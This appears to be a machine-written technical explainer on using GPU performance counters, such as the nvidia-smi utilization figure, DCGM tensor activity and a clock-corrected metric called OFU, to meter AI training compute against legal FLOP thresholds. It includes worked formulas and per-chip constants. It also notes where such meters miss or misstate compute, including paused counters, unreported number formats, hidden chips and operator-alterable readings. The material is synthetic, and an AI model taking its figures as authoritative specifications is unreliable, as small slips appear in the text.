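# GPU performance counters as meters of AI compute: how accurate they are and how easily they can be falsified

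## What is a GPU performance counter, and why use one to measure AI compute?

A GPU performance counter is a small circuit on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip companies use to train and run most large AI models. It counts events inside the chip, such as clock cycles, instructions or bytes moved to and from memory. Chip makers include counters so that programmers can find out why a program runs slowly, and nearly all the software that reads them serves that purpose.

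In the past few years, AI policymakers have also become interested in counters. Several laws and proposed agreements set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or very small quantities. The legal limits are around 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and whoever enforces them needs a way to determine the total. Counters are the cheapest candidate because they are already on the chips.

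### How a GPU does arithmetic

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, is a convenient example because much of the published measurement work concerns it. According to NVIDIA's launch specifications (2022), the main version does its arithmetic in 132 identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A version on a plug-in card has 114.

A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel. It splits its work into many threads, which carry out the same instructions on different data. An SM handles these threads in groups of 32 called warps, and one H100 SM can hold up to 64 warps at a time, according to NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide*. On each clock cycle, schedulers inside the SM look for a warp that is ready and start its next instruction. A warp that is waiting for data from memory stalls. When every warp stalls, the arithmetic units are idle, which is one reason a GPU rarely gets near its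 theoretical speed.

An SM has 128 ordinary cores for 32-bit numbers. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in the same cycle, so together they deliver 256 FLOP per cycle. The SM also has four tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices (grids of numbers) in a single instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives the example of the V100, the first generation with tensor cores, where one tensor instruction multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks and adds a third. Each of the 256 results takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, so one instruction performs 8,192 FLOP.

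On the H100, the tensor cores of one SM perform 4,096 FLOP per cycle with 16-bit numbers, sixteen times what the ordinary cores perform with 32-bit numbers. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic of AI training. Pedersen and colleagues treat the ordinary cores' share as negligible. A meter can therefore capture almost everything a regulator would want to count by measuring one type of unit.

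The theoretical maximum speed of a chip, its peak FLOP/s, follows from three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = number of SMs × FLOP per cycle in each SM × clock speed

For the H100, the first two give 132 × 4,096 = 540,672 FLOP per cycle. NVIDIA's published peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers therefore implies a clock speed of about 1.83 billion cycles per second. With 8-bit numbers the peak doubles. The clock speed varies, however, because the chip adjusts it to stay within power and temperature limits. Pedersen and colleagues saw it swing by hundreds of millions of cycles per second, several times a second, even while a single kernel ran.

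Actual speed falls well short of the peak. Engineers measure the gap with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the number of operations a model's formula requires divided by the number the hardware could have done in the same time at peak speed. In a review of large GPU clusters inside NVIDIA, training jobs averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, while the reviewers considered 35–50% healthy.

### From the circuit to the screen

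A counter is a register that counts how many times a chosen event happens. Each SM has its own set of counters, as does each slice of the large shared cache and each channel to main memory. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 2,785 events that software can select on an H100. The chip cannot count them all at once, so software must first choose which ones to count.

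Suppose a programmer wants to know the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy during one kernel. Wang and colleagues traced the route of such a request. A closed-source NVIDIA library, NVPerf, works out which raw events to count and builds a configuration. A second library, CUPTI, writes the configuration into the chip's monitoring system through the driver, the host computer's software for the GPU. The counters go up as the kernel runs. When the kernel finishes, the monitoring system copies the count from every SM into a buffer in the host computer's ordinary memory. NVPerf then adds or averages these counts and returns one number.

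Firmware, the software that runs on the GPU's own control processors, is also on this route, somewhere between the driver and the circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of hardware controls on AI, describes the counters as accessible through firmware interfaces.

Only the raw count in a reading comes directly from the hardware. Several layers of software turn it into the number on the screen, and the last of them run on a computer that belongs to the operator, meaning whoever owns or administers the machines. Wang and colleagues replaced the final NVPerf step with their own decoder because they wanted values for individual SMs, which NVIDIA's tools have merged into totals and averages since the Turing generation of chips. On the H20, another NVIDIA chip, they compared about 44,000 SM-level metrics with the official results, and every one matched exactly.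 Their success also means that an outsider can check the arithmetic that converts the buffer's contents into the displayed number.

NVIDIA offers several ways to get at readings, and they differ a good deal in how much they would help a regulator.

The most familiar tool is nvidia-smi, a command that prints a table of the GPUs in a machine with their memory use, power draw and utilization percentage. It gets these readings from a library called NVML. Most of them are telemetry, meaning data about a chip's state that software collects while the chip runs. For many years they included little about arithmetic. That changed with Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that NVML can now also sample performance metrics, which nvidia-smi displays.

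NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is the tool for people who run thousands of GPUs. Its documentation for counter-based metrics, *Profiling*, describes values averaged over an interval and reported once per second by default, or at most ten times per second. One metric, tensor activity, is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active, averaged over the SMs. In the documentation's example, a test program keeps the tensor cores of an A100 (the generation before the H100) as busy as it can, and DCGM prints a value of about 0.93 every second. DCGM adds little overhead and needs no change to the programs it watches, so of all these tools it comes closest to a permanent meter. Its readings don't show which kernel or which customer's model produced the activity, and on current drivers it works only with administrator rights.

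Developers who build their own profilers use CUPTI, the library from the example above. Besides reporting totals for a kernel, it can read a chosen set of counters at fixed intervals while programs run normally, as *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (2026) describes. Nsight Compute gives the most detail. It collects more events than the counters can track at once by running the same kernel several times and counting a different set on each pass, a method that *KEET* (2026), a paper on automated performance analysis, describes step by step. This suits a programmer with one slow kernel, but it is impractical for a training run of several months because the chip would repeat most of its work.

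### Why laws count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In April 2026, Ansari still gave the threshold as 10²⁵, but noted proposals to raise it to 10²⁶ and that Article 51(3) allows updates. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. A federal executive order of October 2023 had also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

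Legislators chose this unit because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do and anyone can estimate it before the model exists. A single H100 at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 320 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need about 12 days. At an MFU of 35–50%, which NVIDIA's reviewers called healthy, the same chips would take 23 to 33 days. At the 20% the reviewers found, they would take more than eight weeks. A list of chips and dates is therefore not enough to tell whether a training run crossed the threshold. That also depends on how hard the chips worked, which counters record.

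At present, nobody outside the company checks its compute figures. The European Commission has published a formula for estimating compute, but developers supply the numbers themselves. Ansari found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. SB 53 also leaves the count to the developer.

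Self-reported figures can be wrong without any intent to deceive. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. The hardware counters showed about 26%. The software had estimated the number of operations with a formula that did not fit the model's unusual architecture. New architectures appear all the time, so a regulator who relies on formulas will repeat such errors.

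### The proposal to reuse existing counters

In a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, pointed out that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links to other chips. As Ansari summarises the idea, a manufacturer could adapt these counters and add logic that caps them at a level set by a licence. The RAND report also describes a licensing scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance once its licence expires.

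Performance counters are attractive mostly because they are already in data centres, which saves time and money. Other designs for on-chip metering need new circuits. One would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space is not an obstacle. Another would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure next to the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms in general would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

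*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same argument to propose an even earlier start. It calls for publicly funded computing clusters to begin with the power, clock and temperature readings that GPUs already provide, and to build a shared verification infrastructure on them. The essay acknowledges that operators can forge these readings and presents the exercise as a way to learn.

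The main objection to using performance counters as meters is that they were designed to help programmers debug. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that users can control and reset them directly, which a regulator could not accept in a meter. They would like to see "secure meters" whose values users cannot alter. Ansari considers reusing existing counters the cheapest way to meter compute on the chip, but also the weakest against a determined adversary.

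### Three tests for a meter

The laws set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a particular model. A counter records a chip's activity whether the chip is training that model, answering users' questions or repeating a failed experiment. A metric such as tensor activity is a fraction of clock cycles, so converting it to FLOP requires the clock speed and the number format. The legal thresholds ignore the format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

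A meter can miss compute both inside the chip and outside it. Inside the chip, a meter that measures only the tensor cores misses work done on the ordinary cores, and any meter misses what happens while it is paused. Pauses are part of normal use. DCGM and NVIDIA's developer tools compete for the same counters, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause DCGM whenever they run those tools. During the pause, DCGM returns blank values for every GPU it manages on that machine.

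Another danger is unreported hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively, so a verifier has to know which chips took part in a training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their whole scheme around two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner says they are, and the second is to make sure that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Even a perfect counter on every declared chip would not help find a hidden data centre.

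The operator of a GPU may be able to alter a counter's reading, because the reading passes through firmware, a driver, at least one library and a buffer in ordinary memory before it reaches the screen, and the operator administers the computer that holds most of these. How much that matters depends on the operator's motives. A company that meters its own fleet to save money, as NVIDIA does, has no reason to falsify the readings. A company close to a legal threshold might have one, and a state that has signed a treaty with a rival might put great effort into it. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, but would insist on the enclosed guarantee processor for agreements between states.

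## What does a GPU utilization percentage measure?

The utilization percentage in nvidia-smi, which people usually quote to say how hard a GPU is working, can stay at 100% while the chip does almost no arithmetic. An operator can therefore give a regulator a misleading number without falsifying anything.

NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi defines GPU utilization as the share of time in which at least one kernel was running. Each reading covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. If a kernel runs for that whole period, the reading is 100%, no matter what the kernel does or how little of the chip it uses.

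A single thread can produce a GPU utilization figure of 100%. According to an answer in *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, the figure tracks whether the chip's compute pipe is active, and one thread on one SM is enough to keep it active. Dankel and Wesolowski (2019), in *Optimizing Facebook AI Workloads for NVIDIA GPUs*, described a single-threaded kernel that ran continuously on a chip with 80 SMs. Utilization was 100%, although only about 1% of the chip's SM cycles had any work in them. Baviskar (2025), in *GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric*, gives a similar example for an H100, where a kernel that keeps one of the 132 SMs busy for ten seconds also produces 100%. So does a kernel that only reads and writes memory.

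The percentage can be high even when no program is running. NVIDIA notes that this happens while the driver starts up on a chip with error-correcting memory, because the driver first cleans the memory. On a GPU that an operator has split into partitions for several users, nvidia-smi does not currently report the percentage.

### The DCGM activity fields

Some DCGM fields measure the GPU's work more directly, each as a fraction between 0 and 1 for the interval between two readings.

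**Graphics engine activity** is the fraction of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engines was busy. It measures nearly the same thing as GPU utilization and has the same limitation, since a kernel on one SM raises it as much as a kernel on all of them.

**SM activity** is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one warp on it, averaged over all SMs. Unlike the first two figures, it falls when a kernel uses only part of the chip. A program divides a kernel's threads into blocks, and the GPU places each block on an SM. In NVIDIA's example, a kernel with one fifth as many blocks as the chip has SMs gives a reading of 0.2 if it runs for the whole interval. A kernel that fills every SM for a fifth of the interval gives the same reading.

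*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, tested this on an A100 with 108 SMs by running a kernel that looped for 20 seconds and varying the number of blocks. It found that nvidia-smi often misrepresents how much of a GPU is in use, while SM activity gave an accurate view. The test also shows that SM activity does not measure useful work, since an empty loop still registers as activity.

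Memory delays cause the same problem in real programs, because a warp that is waiting for data counts as active. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with A100s. Across those jobs, SM activity rose and fell closely with memory traffic (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The paper attributes this to stalled warps. NVIDIA describes an SM activity of 0.8 or more as "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use of the GPU, and says that a value below 0.5 probably indicates ineffective use.

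The term "SM utilization" has several meanings. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) uses it for the number of SMs a kernel needs. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the term conventionally refers to an Nsight Compute metric that tracks the throughput of the SM's pipelines and can differ from SM activity. A rule that uses the term would have to name the exact counter.

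**SM occupancy** is the number of warps on an SM as a fraction of the maximum it can hold. An H100 SM holds 64, so a kernel that keeps one warp on every SM has an SM activity of 1 and an occupancy below 0.02. An SM with many warps is more likely to have one ready when others stall. Dankel and Wesolowski's 2019 figures from Facebook show an average of 8 warps out of 64. NVIDIA warns that higher occupancy is not always better. It goes with more effective use when memory bandwidth limits a program, but when arithmetic is the limit, extra warps may just queue for the same units.

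*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance metrics that NVML samples on Hopper chips, which include SM utilization and occupancy. NVML calculates these metrics from counters that accumulate continuously, so the result includes short bursts of activity between two readings. Software cannot retrieve the raw counts directly, which would make it harder for an inspector to redo the calculation.

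**Tensor activity** rises only when SMs issue matrix instructions. A value of 1 corresponds to one tensor instruction every other cycle for the whole interval. NVIDIA points out that a value of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the SMs were fully busy or that all of them were busy a fifth of the time. The difference matters to a programmer diagnosing a slowdown, but the total number of operations is the same either way.

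Low tensor activity can reveal unnoticed problems. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model in training on 256 H100s, where a meter based on tensor activity read lower than the team expected. Someone had left a debugging option on, which made the host computers check every exchange of data between GPUs. The tensor cores were idle for most of each training step. Removing the option raised the reading 2.5-fold. The counters had indicated a problem, but the team needed a profiler to identify it.

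In NVIDIA's A100 test, tensor activity was about 0.93 while the chip ran at roughly 253 trillion FLOP/s, 81% of its published 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. Converting tensor activity to FLOP depends partly on the number format, which DCGM can identify on some chips. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI research institute, lists separate tensor fields for 8-bit, 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit work.

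**Memory activity** is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory. In practice it peaks at about 0.8. It rises when a program copies data or processes more data than the caches can hold, but it does not measure arithmetic. High memory activity while the tensor cores are idle suggests that the program is waiting for data, though NVIDIA advises comparing several fields with the program's actual speed before drawing that conclusion.

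### One minute on one chip

Suppose an H100 spends a minute on a badly tuned training job. For 6 seconds in total, its kernels multiply matrices and keep the tensor cores fully busy. For the other 54 seconds, kernels spread over all 132 SMs copy and rearrange data, and most of their warps are waiting for memory. There are no gaps between kernels. The readings for the minute would be roughly these:

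| Metric | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 100% | A kernel was always running |
| Graphics engine activity | 1.0 | The compute pipe was always busy |
| SM activity | 1.0 | Every SM always held at least one warp |
| Tensor activity | 0.1 | The tensor cores worked for 6 of the 60 seconds |
| Memory activity | 0.7 or more | The copying kernels kept memory near its practical limit |

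At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 6 seconds of tensor work comes to about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what the chip could do in a minute.

Dankel and Wesolowski described a real example at Facebook, a workload in which one data-copying operation took up 95% of the GPU's active time while the profiler's summary showed good utilization. After they rewrote the operation so that each thread wrote a single value, the whole workload ran three times as fast.

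If the ordinary cores instead spent the same 54 seconds of the minute calculating with 32-bit numbers at full speed, GPU utilization, SM activity and tensor activity would not change. But the ordinary cores could add up to about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a meter that used tensor activity alone would miss more than a third of the total. Detecting this work requires another DCGM field, which records activity in the 32-bit pipeline. In *Beyond nvidia-smi*, a 2026 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Panchal demonstrated the extreme case, a 32-bit workload that left the tensor cores completely idle while nvidia-smi showed 100%.

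Ordinary AI training is very different from this. Pedersen and colleagues cite a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of the FLOP in one layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The omission would matter for a program that did its matrix multiplication on the ordinary cores, which would make it much slower.

### How large the gap is in practice

Baviskar's company, Trainy, which manages GPU clusters, helped a customer tune the training of a language model until GPU utilization reached 100%. Trainy then calculated an MFU of only about 20%, meaning that the GPUs were doing about a fifth of their peak arithmetic at full utilization. The main cause was kernels that spent their time on memory traffic. Trainy replaced them with combined versions that read and write memory less often, and also changed how the job was split across GPUs. MFU rose to 38%, and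 Baviskar reports that training became four times as fast. On the same number of chips, a fourfold speedup should have quadrupled the MFU, so something else must have changed as well.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation of LLM Training* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison, based on almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, one chip at a time. The runs varied the batch size, which is the number of text samples the chip processes together. At a batch size of 1, the five NVIDIA chips had GPU utilization of 40–55% and MFU below 1%. At a batch size of 128, utilization was near 90% and MFU was between 15% and 36%. On the A100, MFU rose about seventyfold between the two settings, while utilization roughly doubled. On the sixth chip, from AMD, reported utilization was 100% at every batch size, although MFU ranged from about 1% to 44%.

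Enskat and Wiesner switched off the more efficient kernels for attention, a central operation in language models, so production jobs would probably do better than these MFU values, but the mismatch between the two measures doesn't depend on that. Their power readings suggest why utilization seems plausible as a measure of work. At a batch size of 1, the A100 drew 189 watts, more than 60% of what it drew at 128, while doing about a seventieth of the arithmetic. Moving data takes a lot of electricity, so a chip that is mostly waiting for memory still looks busy judging by its power draw.

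The Perlmutter data also link GPU utilization more closely to power, temperature and SM activity than to tensor activity. Cankur and colleagues compared GPU utilization with 13 other measurements, and those first three had the highest correlations, between 0.76 and 0.78. Tensor activity ranked eighth, behind even the traffic between the GPU and its host computer, so its correlation was at most 0.46. Jobs that used only the tensor cores had an average GPU utilization of just 20%. Perlmutter mostly runs scientific simulations, which rely on 64-bit arithmetic, so these results are weak evidence about a fleet dedicated to training language models.

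For fleets of that kind, the public figures are mostly for MFU alone. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s at a commercial cluster in August and September 2025, and found an average MFU of 25.1%. In 2026 The Information reported that xAI, which had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, had recently run at an MFU of around 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. Neither figure comes with the utilization that nvidia-smi displayed on the same machines. If that utilization was near the 90–100% found in the smaller studies, it overstated the GPUs' arithmetic by a factor of four to nine.

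### What the utilization figure is good for

Administrators use GPU utilization to find chips that nobody is using, and it works well for that. In a blog post, NVIDIA describes using this field on its research clusters to find jobs that had reserved GPUs and left them idle. It counted a job as idle after an hour without GPU activity, and built a service that ended such jobs and freed the chips. Together with other changes, this cut the waste from roughly 5.5% to about 1%. By the same measure, 12% of four-GPU jobs on Perlmutter, which gives every job at least four GPUs, never used three of their GPUs.

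NVIDIA's post also describes a limit of the method. It says that jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently are a more common problem than jobs that don't use them at all, and it treats the two separately. For large training runs, the Kempner Institute's *Performance Monitoring* guide calls MFU "far more meaningful" than the nvidia-smi percentage, although users have to calculate it themselves.

A regulator could still use the utilization figure to set an upper limit on the work done, provided the reading hasn't been falsified, because a GPU can't do AI arithmetic while no kernel is running. Take the ten thousand H100s that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days at peak speed. If their average utilization over those days was 30%, they cannot have done more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the utilization figure alone shows that they stayed below the threshold. For a busy fleet, the limit is too high to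 be much use. At 100% utilization and an MFU of 20%, it is five times the true total.

The ceiling also depends on readings that cover the whole period. When set to report continuously, nvidia-smi takes a reading every five seconds by default, and each reading covers at most one second. At least four of every five seconds go unobserved, so an inspector who wanted a firm ceiling would have to collect readings much more often.

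## How is a counter reading turned into a number of floating-point operations?

An inspector can calculate total FLOP from counter readings in two ways. One is to count the matrix instructions that the tensor cores executed and multiply by the number of operations in each. The other is to multiply tensor activity by the chip's operations per cycle, its clock speed and the time. Only the second method suits a permanent meter.

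### Counting instructions

A V100 tensor instruction performs 8,192 FLOP, so a billion of them perform about 8.2 × 10¹² FLOP. In general, an instruction that produces an M × N matrix performs 2 × M × N × K FLOP, where K is the length of the rows and columns being multiplied.

The number of FLOP per tensor instruction changes from one chip generation to the next. Pedersen and colleagues give the A100's basic instruction as 16 by 8 by 16, or 4,096 FLOP, half the V100's figure. On the H100, a group of warps can execute one larger instruction together. Blackwell, the next generation, has instructions that occupy a whole SM or a pair of SMs, according to an answer in *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active”…*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A regulator therefore can't convert a count of tensor instructions into FLOP without knowing the chip model and the kind of instruction.

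Nsight Compute avoids this problem because it can count tensor operations separately for each number format. Pedersen and colleagues used these counts as their reference for how many operations a chip had performed. For NVIDIA's main family of matrix kernels, they could also predict the count from the block sizes in the kernel's name, always to within 1,000 FLOP of the measured value. By comparison, multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices, about the smallest job in their main tests, takes 4.2 million FLOP.

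Counting instructions does not depend on clock speed, because an instruction performs the same number of operations at any speed. Nsight Compute locks the clock by default while it measures, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*. The tool runs each kernel repeatedly, so it can't be used for a whole training run. An inspector could instead count the operations in one training step and multiply by the number of steps. That would work if all steps were alike, but the inspector would rely on the developer's records for the number of steps.

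### Calculating from tensor activity

Pedersen and colleagues developed the other method for NVIDIA's own fleets and named the result Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). The method uses two DCGM readings, tensor activity and the SM clock speed.

Since the tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic, a chip whose tensor pipeline was active in 40% of cycles performed about 40% of the operations it could have performed in those cycles:

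tensor activity ≈ actual FLOP per cycle ÷ peak FLOP per cycle

The number of cycles in a second varies, however. A chip that has slowed down does the same work in each cycle but gets through fewer cycles, and its published peak assumes the maximum clock speed. The fraction therefore has to shrink in proportion to the clock:

OFU = tensor activity × (SM clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

OFU is an estimate of MFU, the share of its peak speed that the chip achieved. Multiplying it by the peak and the time gives a total:

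total FLOP = OFU × peak FLOP/s × seconds × number of chips

The clock correction can be large. Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices continuously and sampled its clock 1,000 times a second. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz (million cycles per second), compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for this work. At that average speed, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak throughput even with its tensor cores active in every cycle.

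The H100 has two maximum clock speeds. Its SMs can run at up to 1,980 MHz on full 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, but only 1,830 MHz when the tensor cores work in lower-precision formats, which include all the usual formats for AI training. The lower limit is probably there to control power, since dense matrix multiplication keeps so many circuits busy at once. NVIDIA's published 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s assumes the lower limit, so an inspector who used that peak with a maximum clock of 1,980 MHz would get a total 7.6% too low.

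Mistakes of this kind are avoidable, because the maximum clock speed cancels out. The peak is the operations per cycle times the maximum clock, and OFU divides by the same maximum. What remains is:

total FLOP = tensor activity × FLOP per chip per cycle × actual clock speed × seconds × number of chips

A regulator would then need only one constant for each chip model and number format. For 16-bit numbers the constants are:

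| Chip | SMs | FLOP per SM per cycle | FLOP per chip per cycle | Maximum clock for 16-bit tensor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 1,024 | 81,920 | 1,530 MHz |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 221,184 | 1,410 MHz |
| H100 (main version) | 132 | 4,096 | 540,672 | 1,830 MHz |
| GB200 (each GPU) | 148 | 8,192 | 1,212,416 | 2,062 MHz |

The V100 and A100 constants follow from the published peaks of 125 and 312 trillion FLOP/s and the clock speeds in *H100 white paper*, an online summary of NVIDIA's specifications. NVIDIA has not published a separate clock limit for the tensor cores of the Blackwell-based GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used the SM's limit of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s.

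When an H100 does little tensor work, its SM clock could read as high as 1,980 MHz, which is above the tensor cores' own limit. The formula would then overstate the work by up to 8%.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 H100s train a model for 30 days with 16-bit numbers, at an average tensor activity of 40% and a steady clock speed of 1,600 MHz.

1. The clock ratio is 1,600 ÷ 1,830, or 0.874, so OFU is 0.40 × 0.874, or about 35%.
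2. Each chip performs 35% of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is about 346 trillion FLOP/s.
3. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so each chip performs about 9.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
4. The thousand chips together perform about 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a eleventh of the EU's threshold.

Tensor activity and clock speed both vary during a real run, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. Suppose a chip spends half its time on heavy matrix work, with a tensor activity of 0.8 at 1,400 MHz, and the other half waiting for data at 1,980 MHz with its tensor cores idle. Its average tensor activity is 0.4 and its average clock speed is 1,690 MHz, but multiplying these averages overstates the work by 21%, because the clock ran faster while the tensor cores were idle. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying the two readings for each sample and then averaging the products. A regulator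 who received only monthly averages could not do this.

### The missing number format

The H100's tensor cores perform twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the tensor activity reading is the same for both. The thousand chips in the example would have performed 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they had used 8-bit numbers throughout, or 4.5 × 10²³ if they had used TF32, a shortened 32-bit format that runs at half the 16-bit speed.

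With the same readings from ten thousand chips, the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the arithmetic were 16-bit, just under the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵. If it were 8-bit, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

OFU measures how close a chip came to its peak in whichever number format it was using, and it requires no information about the model. This suits NVIDIA's purposes because it is what an engineer wants to know, but it can mislead a regulator, as a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs illustrates. The run normally used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and during several debugging periods the team switched to 16-bit only. Each GPU performed about as many FLOP per second as before, but OFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. A regulator who multiplied OFU by one fixed peak would have wrongly recorded an increase in compute. On these chips the 4-bit peak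 is four times the 16-bit peak, so the possible error is larger than on the H100.

A run in several formats needs a peak that reflects the mixture. Pedersen and colleagues calculate one as follows, where F is the number of FLOP in each format and P is the chip's peak in that format:

effective peak = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

The denominator is the time the chip would need to do all the work at full speed. If an H100 does 80% of its operations in 8-bit and 20% in 16-bit, its effective peak is about 1,650 trillion FLOP/s.

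This formula is circular for a meter because it requires the number of operations in each format, which is what the meter is supposed to measure. An ordinary average of the peaks, weighted by the share of time spent on each format, works just as well. The same H100 spends two thirds of its tensor time on 8-bit work and one third on 16-bit work, which also gives about 1,650 trillion operations per second. Counters that separate the formats, such as the DCGM tensor fields that the Kempner Institute lists, could supply the shares of time.

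Even an honest developer's account of which format a run used is less reliable, because NVIDIA's matrix library chooses a kernel for each multiplication according to the matrix shapes, the format and the chip. Pedersen and colleagues note that the library may give TF32 work to kernels that rely heavily on the 16-bit pipeline, so the format specified in the program can differ from the one the circuits use.

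NVIDIA defines tensor activity to include integer matrix work as well as 16-bit work. On the H100, 8-bit integer operations run at the same peak rate as 8-bit floating-point operations, according to preliminary figures in NVIDIA's description of the chip's architecture. California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so the integer work would not need to be subtracted. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so an inspector would have to subtract it.

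### A check against NVIDIA's own test

NVIDIA's A100 test reached about 253 trillion FLOP/s at a tensor activity of 0.93. Without a clock correction, the formula would give 290 trillion FLOP/s (0.93 × 312 trillion), which is 15% too high.

A reduced clock speed would account for the difference. The sample output does not show the clock, but the formula gives the speed that would fit:

253 ÷ (0.93 × 312) × 1,410 MHz ≈ 1,230 MHz

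This figure is calculated rather than measured. It is 87% of the A100's maximum, which is plausible for a chip under full load, given that the H100 in the continuous matrix test averaged 74% of its maximum. But anything else that made the tensor cores do less than their full work in an active cycle would leave the same gap. Repeating the test on an A100 while recording both clock speed and activity could settle the question.

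### Definitions that change between generations

Multiplying the instruction rate at full tensor activity by the FLOP in each instruction can give the wrong peak. NVIDIA defines full activity as one tensor instruction every other cycle, and a V100 instruction performs 8,192 FLOP, which implies 4,096 FLOP per cycle in each SM. That is four times the V100's real peak of 1,024. The word "instruction" must refer to different things in the two figures, probably because the chip breaks the 16-by-16 multiplication into smaller steps. The same calculation gives the correct peak of 2,048 for the A100, whose instruction performs 4,096 FLOP, but this may be a coincidence. A rule for meters would be safer if it defined full activity as the chip's peak FLOP per cycle, without mentioning instructions.

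On Blackwell chips, even the counter's name is ambiguous. Nsight Compute shows separate percentages for a "Tensor" pipeline and a "TC" pipeline, though TC stands for "Tensor Core". NVIDIA defines these as different pipelines and lists Blackwell's new matrix instructions under TC. The developer who started the forum thread had a program containing only these new instructions and did not understand why the Tensor pipeline was busy.

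According to the answer in the thread, the Tensor counter tracks the units that multiply, which are in the four partitions of each SM, as in earlier generations. The TC unit, which is new in Blackwell, takes the new instructions from a queue and issues them to the multiplying units, so one instruction raises both counters. The TC unit also handles some instructions that multiply nothing, so its activity can exceed that of the multiplying units, although the two are usually close. A compute meter should use the Tensor counter. A regulation from the Hopper years that required "tensor core activity" could lead a Blackwell operator to report the TC counter instead.

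### The European Commission's formula

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating training compute. It lets a developer calculate operations from the model's design or from the hardware. The formula for the hardware approach is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak FLOP/s of each chip, and U is the average "GPU utilisation". If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

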